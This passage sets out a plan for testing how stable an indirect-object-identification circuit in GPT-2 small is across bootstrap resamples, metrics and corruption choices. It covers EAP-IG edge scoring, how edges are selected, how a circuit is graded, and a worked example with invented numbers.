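| Search prompts | 1,000 prompts in 15 wordings, half in each name order | 100 bootstrap resamples, then each name order alone |
| Replacement values | Corrupted prompt with a third name | Corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, then position-wise means for each wording |
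| Metric | Logit difference | KL divergence |
| Edge scores | EAP-IG with five steps, averaged over prompts | CEAP and EAP-IG with 200 steps each |
| Selection | 400 edges by absolute score, with the greedy procedure of Hanna and colleagues | 100, 200, 800 and 1,600 edges |
| Grading | 1,000 new prompts, only the selected edges intact, third-name corruption | Position-wise means, then prompts the model gets wrong |

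The two metrics and three kinds of replacement value interact, so the plan should test all six combinations, as a multiverse analysis does. With 100 resamples per combination, the researcher needs 600 circuits but only six rounds of edge scoring, because EAP-IG averages scores over prompts and each prompt's scores can be reused across resamples. Storing those scores takes about 130 megabytes per combination.

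All six combinations should use the same resamples, so that differences between them don't come from the prompts. Each resample should also have equal numbers of the two name orders. The other variations can start from the main run alone. EAP-IG has no random step, but a researcher who uses ACDC should also shuffle the heads within each layer, and one who learns masks should repeat the search with at least 20 seeds.

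Grading a circuit requires both the ratio of mean logit differences and the total absolute error, because opposite errors can cancel in the ratio. It should also include circuit error, for comparison with the bootstrap results. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on only about 0.9% of prompts, so testing whether the circuit repeats the model's mistakes takes about 10,000 prompts, which would yield about 90 mistakes. Researchers can also search for a second circuit that passes the same tests by penalizing overlap with the first.

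Researchers should publish every edge's selection frequency along with the main circuit. With invented numbers, they might report that the 400-edge circuit has a mean Jaccard index of 0.72 over 100 resamples and a circuit error of 4%. They might also report that 280 edges appear in at least 90% of the main run's resamples, and that 150 of those meet that threshold in all six combinations.

This circuit would miss the 0.8 threshold, so the researcher shouldn't present all 400 edges as the IOI mechanism. The researcher would next test the 280 edges and the 150 edges separately. If the 280 edges did the task and the 150 did not, the researcher could report the 280 as a circuit that is stable across samples for one metric and one kind of corruption, and the 150 as a smaller set that recurs across the other settings but isn't enough by itself.
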